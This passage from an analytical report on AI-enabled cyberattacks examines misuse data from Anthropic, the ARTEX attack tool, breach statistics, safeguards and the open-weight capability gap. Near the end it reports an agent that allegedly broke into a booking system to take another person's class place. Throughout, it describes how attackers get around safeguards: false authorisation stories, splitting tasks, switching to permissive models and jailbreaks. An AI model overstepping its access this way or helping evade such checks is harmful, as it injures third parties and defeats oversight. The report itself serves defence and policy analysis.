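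The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. This was mostly a shift from low to medium risk. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, includes the first 11 months of Anthropic's data, which cover 793 accounts. Fewer than 1% of those accounts were in the high or critical categories.

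Guru and colleagues think the rise in risk scores partly reflects a real change in behaviour. Requests for help finding accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and requests for help with automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Phishing requests fell by 8.6%. These changes fit that explanation but are small compared with the jump in risk scores.

The authors acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. Suppose Anthropic caught 100 medium-risk and 200 low-risk accounts in the first half. If it then got better at spotting medium-risk accounts and caught 250 of them and another 200 low-risk ones, the medium-risk share would rise from 33% to 56% even if attackers hadn't changed their behavior.

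According to Verizon, Anthropic scores accounts partly by how many times its detectors have flagged them. A more sensitive detector could therefore also raise an account's score even if the user's behavior hasn't changed.

### Skill and risk

To see whether skilled people were more dangerous in other ways, Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score and compared skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the other components combined (0.28 squared).

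The number of techniques was an equally poor guide to risk, with a correlation of 0.27. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The number also varied little with skill. The least skilled people averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study.

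Using Claude to move through a breached network was a better sign of high risk. The 54 accounts that did so scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Part of this difference comes from the scoring method, which gives that activity one of the highest weights.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the difference between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration". They use "orchestration" to mean building software that lets a model link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human input. The weak correlation supports their claim about technical skill, but only for people whom Anthropic caught. The most skilled attackers may be better at making their requests look harmless. If so, many of them would be missing from the data, and skill would seem to matter less than it does.

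### Why the figures are not a crime rate

Anthropic's study can't show how common misuse is, because it includes neither a full count of misuse nor a population to compare it with. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned, chosen because they contained enough detail to analyse. Anthropic doesn't say how many other accounts it banned or how many attackers it failed to notice.

This selection probably favours people who told Claude a lot about what they were doing, and many attackers reveal less. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or part of an attack. A person who makes only such requests may never be banned, and even if they are, their account may contain too little detail for a study like Anthropic's.

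The number of accounts can also differ from the number of attackers or attacks. One Russian-speaking malware developer ran several ChatGPT accounts, so counting accounts would count that person more than once. OpenAI could see the code the developer requested but couldn't verify what happened to it afterwards.

Anthropic designed the score, applied it to its own users and interpreted the results. It also can't see what people do with other companies' models. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that neutral statistics on language model use are scarce. They cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, where Chinese companies had more than a 35% share in May 2026. Those figures leave out people who go directly to a developer, so they only roughly indicate how much use American developers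 can't observe.

### Attack tools on the open internet

One example of that unobserved use involves ARTEX, a free tool that directs a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer made it for security teams to test systems they own or have permission to test. Attackers then used it against South Korean banks. The developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, but copies remained available.

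Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reports 2,557 systems that were running ARTEX or had run it before. Ten of them were so badly configured that anyone could read their full databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that these ten operators mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, and that only three had set up American ones. Safeguards hindered only one operator, who was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and switched to more permissive Chinese models.

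Such a person might appear in Anthropic's records as someone who made a few bad requests and left. Anthropic would see that its safeguards worked but not that the attack continued on another model. The ten databases are too few to show what attackers in general prefer, and they came from people careless enough to expose them.

One operator gave LLM agents 292 objectives in a campaign against cryptocurrency services. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, or almost 1,400 per objective, with no further prompting. They reported 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft.

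*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports that Censys found 1,465 hosts with exposed ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators control the agents. That is close to the 1,608 live systems in Check Point's study, published the same day. The security company Intezer later counted 8,427 consoles between 1 June and 24 November, with about 4,200 online in the final week of that period. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), from The Hacker News, reports that fewer than ten new consoles appeared a week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the developer withdrew the code.

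These figures show that people quickly took up a capable attack tool, but not that thousands of criminals did. Many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers, and Intezer counted a console again if it moved to a new address. Half the consoles stayed reachable for no more than eight days, so many users may have tried the tool and lost interest. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the consoles were in use alongside other malicious tools. That is better evidence of bad intent, but it doesn't show what the rest were used for.

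Withdrawing the code didn't necessarily cause the surge either. News of the bank attacks had already made ARTEX famous, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. People copied the translation more than 6,900 times in under seven weeks.

Decoy servers avoid some of these problems because nobody has a legitimate reason to break into one. However, the decoys that recorded 35,000 attack sessions last winter imitated exposed AI systems, so they measured demand for free model access. They can't show what share of attacks on ordinary companies comes from agents.

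### What shows up in breaches

If AI made attackers much more successful, records of breaches should eventually show it. Verizon's report covers more than 22,000 breaches, with data from police forces, insurers, law firms and investigators. Verizon collected the incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so the report misses almost all of the agent attacks of 2026.

Phishing made up 44% of the network break-in methods that people in Anthropic's data sought AI help with. But the share of breaches in Verizon's records that began with phishing has barely changed in recent years, so attackers who use AI to write better emails apparently aren't getting into many more organisations as a result. However, the total number of breaches could have risen while phishing's share stayed steady, and Verizon doesn't cover fraud against individuals.

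Attacks through software flaws started 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and overtook stolen passwords for the first time. The 31% includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. The headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) wrongly attributes all of these breaches to AI-assisted attacks.

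Slower repairs could explain part of the increase. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%. The median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days. Even an attacker without AI would therefore have found more unfixed flaws in 2025 than in 2024.

Other companies publish more dramatic figures. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89% in 2025, according to News Times' *ai related data breaches surging verizon report says* (2026). The figure counts attacks by groups that use AI, so it may include attacks in which AI played little part. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks, led by faked voices or images and AI-assisted malware. IBM studied 602 organisations, all of which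 had suffered breaches, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. Such a sample can show how attackers got in, but not how likely an organisation is to be attacked.

Neither increase measures uplift, which is how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it. When a criminal who would have attacked anyway uses a chatbot to write the email, the count of AI-driven attacks rises by one, even if the victim loses the same amount as without AI.

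### The dispute over uplift

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including hackers, scammers and propagandists. It found that they kept adding AI to their existing methods to work faster. In its latest hacking cases, it saw no new tactics and no sign that its models had provided "novel offensive capabilities". But by September 2026, Anthropic was arguing that technical skill no longer separates states from individuals.

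The two companies disagree less than it seems, because they were answering different questions. In the case of the Russian-speaking malware developer, OpenAI asked whether ChatGPT gave the person anything they couldn't have got from public sources. This is a sensible way to check whether a model supplied secret knowledge, but it doesn't measure how much work the model saved. Suppose an amateur would need 500 hours to learn to build a tool from public manuals, and an agent builds it in an afternoon. By OpenAI's test, the agent has added nothing, even though the amateur would probably have given up without it.

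The evidence also comes from different periods. OpenAI's cases predate a generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Happe and colleagues report that one experimental hacking agent succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with newer models. A finding that was correct in October 2025 could easily have been wrong a few months later. Verizon's team warned that their own assessment of AI "might be obsolete" by the time they published it.

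Happe and colleagues reviewed abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that attackers use language models to speed up their work but rarely for novel attacks, and they argue that the skill needed for hacking has dropped sharply. Their review is useful for comparing the companies' claims, but it can't independently confirm them because it relies on the same reports.

These datasets provide only indirect evidence of uplift, because none of them compares similar attackers with and without agents. That evidence is much stronger for some kinds of uplift than for others.

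### Speed and scale

There is good evidence that AI saves attackers time, because companies that disagree about much else have all observed it. Attackers using OpenAI's models wanted quicker debugging and translation, and Google describes research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common uses. Agents have since saved time during attacks too. In one case, they copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours.

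How much this speed matters depends on the defender. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that attackers use AI to start exploiting known flaws within hours instead of months. Even organisations that fix their systems typically take weeks, so an attack that begins the day a flaw becomes public will run into hardly any repaired systems, while one that begins two months later will run into many. But the release doesn't compare attackers who use AI with those who don't, so it's unclear how much of the change is due to AI.

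AI also lets a few people attempt more. Google saw the North Korean group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. Google judged that the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. Check Point Research describes one developer who used AI to produce VoidLink, an attack framework of 88,000 lines of code. If one person wrote 100 finished lines a day by hand, that much code would take almost four working years.

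More attempts don't always lead to more harm. The ARTEX operator's agents did an enormous amount of work but earned the operator no money, and phishing's share of breaches stayed flat even though attackers could use AI to write their emails. A large increase in attempts can still burden defenders, who have to investigate failed attacks too.

### Skill

The evidence that agents replace skill comes partly from Anthropic's correlation and partly from individual intrusions, such as those by the man who broke into 14 companies with badly spelled instructions. The intrusions are more persuasive because the man's logs show an agent doing the technical work in break-ins that succeeded. Anthropic's data show that unskilled people ask for help with a wide range of techniques, but not that they could use the help they get.

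Anthropic uses orchestration instead of skill to distinguish the most dangerous groups, but orchestration also takes skill. The Chinese espionage group had to design software that split an attack into parts and ran them in a useful order, which an amateur couldn't have done easily in 2025. ARTEX changes this by providing ready-made orchestration to anyone who can install it. If attackers can download orchestration software, orchestration will soon stop distinguishing the most dangerous groups.

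States still have advantages that an agent doesn't provide, such as analysts to interpret stolen secrets and protection from arrest. An individual may now match a state's technical work in a break-in but be unable to do as much with the access. The claim that skill no longer separates individuals from states is therefore plausible for breaking in, but much weaker for the whole operation.

There is also evidence that AI can raise attackers' skill without raising their success. Verizon suggests that language models help inexperienced groups write better English, or whatever language their victims speak, but that this may not fool more people. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) quotes Check Point's head of research as saying that the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and others is disappearing. The 14 break-ins support this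 for technical work, but the failed thefts by ARTEX's agents suggest that making money remains harder.

### Novelty and Google's zero-day

Most attackers in Anthropic's data asked AI for help with techniques that attackers already used routinely. Verizon's researchers counted how many known hacking tools already used each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques were used by only one known tool or none.

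This method can't find a new technique, because Anthropic sorted everything into a catalogue of known ones. It also can't distinguish new flaws from old ones, because breaking in through a flaw nobody has seen before and through one that has been public for five years can both count as the same technique. Guru and colleagues note that the catalogue also has no entry for an agent that plans and runs a whole attack by itself.

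A finding from May 2026 is a better test of the claim that AI adds nothing new. Google discovered that prominent criminal groups were planning a mass attack using a zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems. The flaw let an intruder who had a valid username and password skip the second identity check at login. Google worked with the software's maker to disclose the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

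Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, though it doesn't believe the model was Gemini. The code had a textbook style, explanatory comments and a severity rating that the model had invented. These features are convincing evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

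Google links AI to the discovery partly because of the type of flaw. The software's developer had coded an exception that contradicted the login rules. Conventional scanners tend to miss such contradictions because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Language models can often spot them by working out what the developer meant the code to do. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that AI found the flaw, since human experts find logical errors too.

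If Google is right, AI gave these criminals something new, a flaw that nobody else knew about, so the victims would have had no update to install. But the attack was of a familiar kind, and skilled people were finding such flaws, known as zero-days, long before language models existed. Google also doesn't say whether the criminals used an agent or a chatbot. The case therefore doesn't establish how much an agent added, or whether these criminals could have found the flaw without AI.

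There is far less doubt that models can find new flaws. According to Happe and colleagues, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days across major operating systems and browsers, and the company limited access to the model. It is unclear how often attackers use models to find new flaws, but Google's case is one of the few public signs that they have started.

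### Who gains from each claim

Nearly everyone who publishes this evidence sells something related to it. OpenAI's finding that its models added no new capabilities protects the company from blame. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to commit them. Even if that estimate is right, it doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it enables, because one scammer can target thousands of people.

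Anthropic has mixed incentives. Evidence that Claude helps attackers could damage the company's reputation and invite regulation, but it also makes Claude look powerful and supports Anthropic's argument that defenders need AI too. Anthropic runs a programme that lets verified security professionals use its models for work that its safeguards might otherwise block. Google sells both AI models and security services, and its account of the zero-day also promotes its own AI tools for finding and fixing flaws.

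Security companies usually gain when customers feel threatened. Check Point sells protection for AI agents. Lake (2026) argues in *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* that ARTEX shows why defenders need first-hand data from internet scans, which Censys sells. On the same page where IBM reports a rise in AI-driven attacks, it claims that using AI and automation extensively in security saves companies $1.93 million.

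These interests are a reason to give more weight to evidence that doesn't help the company publishing it, though they don't make the findings false. Check Point reported that the ARTEX campaign earned nothing, although a campaign that stole millions would have made a better sales pitch. One of its executives also told Defense One (2026) that the attacks seen by July did not yet amount to fully autonomous hacking. Anthropic's admission that better detection may explain some of its 33% to 56% rise is credible for the same reason.

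Verizon also sells security services, but its phishing comparison has an advantage over the other figures because it compares one company's records of what attackers asked for with separate records of how attackers got in. Repeating this comparison with the 2026 breaches and data from several AI developers would be a much better test of whether agents are making attacks more successful.

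## How AI developers prevent and detect misuse

Anyone who runs an agent on a commercial AI service sends every step of its work through the developer's computers. The developer can therefore refuse requests, close the account and warn the victims. It can do none of this when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, so strong safeguards on one service may only lead attackers to use something else.

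### A request's path through a hosted service

Someone who wants an agent to break into a clinic's server and copy the patient records first needs an account. When they sign up, the developer can check details such as an email address and a payment card, but can't tell what they plan to do. An attacker can pass these checks with little effort or expense, because developers want honest customers to be able to sign up easily. Opening an Anthropic account is free and requires no billing information, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security professionals. Running an agent for long does cost money.

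The model then reads the request. Developers train models to refuse harmful tasks, though a refusal takes only a minute of an attacker's time. To judge whether a task is harmful, the model can use the whole conversation and everything its tools return. These may show that the server belongs to a clinic, but the model can't check with the clinic whether it hired this person to test its security.

Automated filters check the same traffic. Some are classifiers, separate programs that sort requests and replies into permitted and forbidden. Others are probes, which check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Guru and colleagues report that filters on Anthropic's most capable models block activity such as ransomware development and mass data theft as it happens. A filter may stop an attack even when a false story about an authorised test gets the model to comply. If a filter stops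 the agent halfway through the clinic's network, the attacker has to step in and loses much of the benefit of an unattended agent.

Safeguards work less reliably when an attacker spreads a harmful task across many requests. Investigators can partly make up for this because they see weeks of activity and can compare accounts. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous users often look ordinary in the number and type of techniques they ask about. Anthropic is therefore developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps or choose their next target without human input. But investigations take time, and attackers can do harm before one is finished. The activist who attacked European political parties continued for a month, and a clinic could lose its records in an afternoon.

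A ban ends the attacker's access and interrupts any unfinished work. Anthropic also gives governments and other companies technical traces of the operation and descriptions of its methods. Sharing this information can disrupt an attacker more than the ban does. The attacker can regain access to the model with a new account, but a security company that recognises the attacker's servers and malware can still block them. OpenAI notes that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, so other companies can often stop parts of an operation that the AI developer can't reach.

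### How quickly a ban has to come

In the invented example used earlier, an agent's attempt costs $0.50 and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so the attacker breaks even at $500 per success. Suppose each new account costs the attacker $20 in money and trouble. Banning each account after 100 attempts adds $0.20 to the cost of each attempt and raises the break-even value to $700. Banning it after 10 attempts adds $2 and raises the break-even value to $2,500.

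A slow ban barely reduces the profit from mass-produced attacks, even if the developer eventually catches everyone. It matters more to a spy with a few valuable targets, who may lose access to the model in the middle of an intrusion. Both effects are weaker when attackers buy stolen accounts, because some sellers replace banned accounts for free.

### How often models refuse

In 2024, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published *AgentHarm*, an early test of refusals with 110 malicious tasks for agents. Leading models of the time often complied even when nobody tried to trick them, but those models are long out of date. The results for 2026 models concern hacking, so they don't show how well those models refuse to help with fraud or propaganda.

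*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but none worked against Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai. Simple techniques are also a weak test of Claude because, as the research on hijacked agents showed, a defence that stops every standard attack may fail against an attacker who adapts.

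Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused none of the hacking tasks that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it, so the testers needed no techniques to get around refusals, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In an earlier round of tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, but this barely slowed the testers down. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, to help them.

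Safeguards on closed models fail too. In June 2026, the US government intervened over a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that affected Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. Refusals also did little to stop the man who broke into 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, appeared in only one of the misuse cases it disclosed for December 2025 to August 2026. That case involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The low count is encouraging, and Anthropic says the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to do harmful hacking tasks. But few people had access to Mythos, and Fable was publicly available for less than three months of the period, which left little time for attackers to misuse it or for investigators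 to notice.

### Requests that could come from either side

A security tester hired by the clinic might make the same request as the thief, asking an agent to find a weak point in the server and check that it lets someone in. A filter that checks only the request can't solve this dual-use problem.

Even a very accurate filter mostly blocks harmless requests if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. About ten of every eleven blocked requests would be harmless. The developer could loosen the filter to block fewer harmless requests, but more attacks would get through.

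Anthropic designed the filters on Claude Fable 5 to block, for all users, requests that would help attackers far more than defenders, such as those for ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and software that hides from security products. Defenders seldom need to build ransomware, so blocking it hinders them little. Finding and testing flaws is much more useful to them, and Anthropic now directs people who do the riskier kinds to its Cyber Verification Program.

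Instead of blocking a request, a developer can send it to a weaker model, as Anthropic's safeguards did with some requests when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Innocent users still get an answer, while attackers get less capable help. This works only if the weaker model can't do the harmful task well enough to be useful to an attacker. Switching models can also make an agent easier for outsiders to hijack, as a similar safeguard did in the coding tests of Fable 5.1.

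### Verified access

Anthropic introduced the Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with a single level of access. Since October, it has had three:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
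| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals prove their identity with a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their business registration number, and those that want to carry out attacks must also show that they do so professionally. For example, a small testing firm without industry accreditation must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the highest level.

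Even after approval, extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage remain forbidden at every level. Anthropic told one member in September that it would continue to block ransomware development whatever their status. A security company also needs separate permission to use its access on behalf of clients. The clients may receive finished work, but Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let them prompt the model.

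These checks establish who an applicant is and what their job is, which a filter can't learn from a request, but not what an employee will do later. A verified account would be worth far more to a thief than an ordinary one, which presumably explains the programme's strict rules on credentials. Organisations at every level must replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest level will no longer accept long-lived keys.

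OpenAI's equivalent is called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that many defenders should get advanced hacking abilities, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In May, OpenAI began offering a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as a limited preview, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

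### What honest users give up

In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Anthropic's new filters blocked a request in April. Helton had asked Claude Code to help find interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. One person's experience doesn't show how often this happens, and Anthropic hasn't published a rate on the programme's page. Anthropic does warn that even approved members may have permitted work blocked, and it gives them a form for reporting mistakes.

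Waiting for access can also leave defenders exposed. In Google's November case, attackers turned newly released security fixes into attacks without waiting for anyone's approval. A testing team that waits more than two weeks for access can't check its own systems with the same tools in time. Independent researchers are worse off because they can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't include writing exploits. Many of them look for flaws in the small, neglected programs that cheap attacks put at risk.

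The programme requires members to let Anthropic keep records of their work so that it can look for misuse, which raises a privacy problem. A tester's records may describe unfixed flaws that would let an attacker into a client's systems. Keeping a copy at Anthropic gives thieves another place to steal the records from, and the client may never have agreed to that. Anthropic already exempts some organisations from retention for internal work. It also plans a system that would let eligible organisations store the data in cloud accounts they control.

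Investigators need retained records to reconstruct a month-long campaign. But defenders who object to data retention can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the developer receives no data. Strict retention rules could therefore push careful defenders towards the same models that banned attackers use.

### Models that developers hold back

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can release a model only to selected organisations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the programme has dozens of members, including Amazon, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, but not Anthropic's rival OpenAI. By Anthropic's count, members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

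The choice of members matters because a flaw may go unfound if no member uses or examines the program that contains it. Large technology companies maintain much of the world's essential software, so giving them early access protects many people who are not members. It does less for a volunteer who maintains a small program used in thousands of clinics.

The US government's intervention in June took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that after about two weeks, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted American organisations, largely Glasswing members, while Fable 5 stayed offline longer. Taking a model offline stops its misuse completely, but it also stops people who were using it to find and fix flaws.

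In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. The pause is stronger evidence about the filters than a favourable test result would be, because it delayed products that Anthropic could have sold.

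The pause may cost Anthropic less than it seems, however. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, at a time when people concerned about AI safety were increasingly criticising the company. The rise could have other causes, and customers may be less patient than investors if competitors release better models during the pause.

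Developers of open-weight models have fewer options, because they can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to find serious software flaws and perhaps fix a few, but organisations typically take more than a month to install a fix.

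Moonshot tried to make its model less useful to attackers by removing hacking data before publishing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The British institute still found the model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three simulated company networks. The model might have been even more capable with the data, but attackers care only about what it can do now. A model that is very good at writing and understanding code can probably do much of what a hacker needs without special training.

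### Whether banned users move elsewhere

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers choose. This is true of any single system, but an attacker can choose among many and needs only one that is capable enough and will not refuse. If everyone Anthropic bans continues with another model, the bans do more to protect Anthropic's reputation than to protect victims.

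Some attackers switch to another developer's models. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, and gave the example of the Chinese operator whose campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. One ARTEX operator responded to Anthropic's safeguards by switching to more permissive Chinese models. These cases don't show how many banned users switch or how many give up.

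Other attackers work hard to keep using closed models. They buy stolen accounts even as prices rise, and one criminal group tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. People wouldn't go to this trouble if free models were just as useful to them. Losing access to a closed model therefore hinders an attacker, and how much depends largely on how far the free models lag behind the closed ones.

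*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, scored 160 on Epoch's index of hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that score between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

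The British institute had made its own estimates in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It repeated the comparison in December with newer models and new simulated networks:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
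|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, July, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The last figure is the time from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi's weights in November. The estimates aren't fully comparable, because Epoch counts back from the day of its comparison, while the British institute compares release dates. GLM-5.3 had come out by mid-August, so the institute's method would give a gap closer to four or five months. Either way, the gap is shorter than the 6 to 10 months the institute measured through most of 2025, but it doesn't seem to have shrunk further since July.

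The gap between open-weight and closed models may be shorter for misuse that depends less on hacking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on general ability and found Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models. A romance scammer or propagandist who loses a ChatGPT account and switches to an open-weight model is probably set back even less, since older models already write well enough for scams and propaganda.

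### How much an older model holds attackers back

A delay protects victims only if attackers need the newest abilities. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that they mostly don't, because criminal groups gain from having a reasonably good agent help with many ordinary tasks and aren't held up by one hard task that only the best model can do. An open-weight model lets them run such an agent in private. The attacks in 2026 largely support Saxe's argument, since the intruders relied mostly on stolen passwords and known flaws.

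CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, was less alarmed about GLM-5.2. It judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both this and the more alarmed assessment can be right, because the gap in capability matters much more to someone looking for new flaws in a browser than to someone trying stolen passwords.

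Attackers who switch models don't necessarily pay more. The British institute found that one long run through its simulated network cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful attack for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These networks had no defenders, so a real attack would probably take more attempts.

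The July prices are for the developers' own hosted services, where Z.ai or DeepSeek could in principle watch for misuse as Anthropic does. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model on hardware the developer doesn't control. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. Ordinary computers don't have that much memory, so most attackers would have to rent a server or break into one. Renting leaves a payment record that investigators can follow even when the AI developer can't see how the model is being used.

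### What six months buys defenders

The British institute describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because those who can use the best closed models can look for flaws before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards. For example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by late September Fasano and colleagues considered GLM-5.3 similarly strong at building complete attacks, so Glasswing members had about five months to look for flaws.

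Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. If defenders fixed half of the remaining flaws every 43 days, the median repair time in Verizon's records, they would fix about 95% of Glasswing's 10,000 in six months, leaving about 500. If they fixed only 26% of the 10,000, the share Verizon found for flaws known to be under attack, 7,400 would be left. These rough calculations suggest that the benefit of a delay depends more on how fast defenders repair their systems than on whether the delay is five months or seven.

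A head start also doesn't help when a fix itself reveals the weakness. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users and gave them to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers could do the same with any program whose fixes become public before its users can install them. Software makers can reduce this risk, whatever AI developers do, by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

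By October, flaws were being found faster than they were fixed. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes emergency responders strained by a wave of serious flaws that month, which people called "Black October". Lambert sees the extra effort as a sign that the system is working, but expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

Open-weight models also help with the repairs. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. That objection is strongest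 for organisations with few technical staff, such as a hospital that may have free access to the same model as the gang but nobody to install the fixes it suggests.

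## Liability, regulation and the incentives of developers

Someone told an AI agent to get them a place in a full fitness class in Australia. The agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took away another customer's place. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) treats this as a low-stakes preview of what agents with more access might do. The user wanted a place and the developer wanted a satisfied customer, but the loss fell on someone outside their transaction. Economists call this an external cost.

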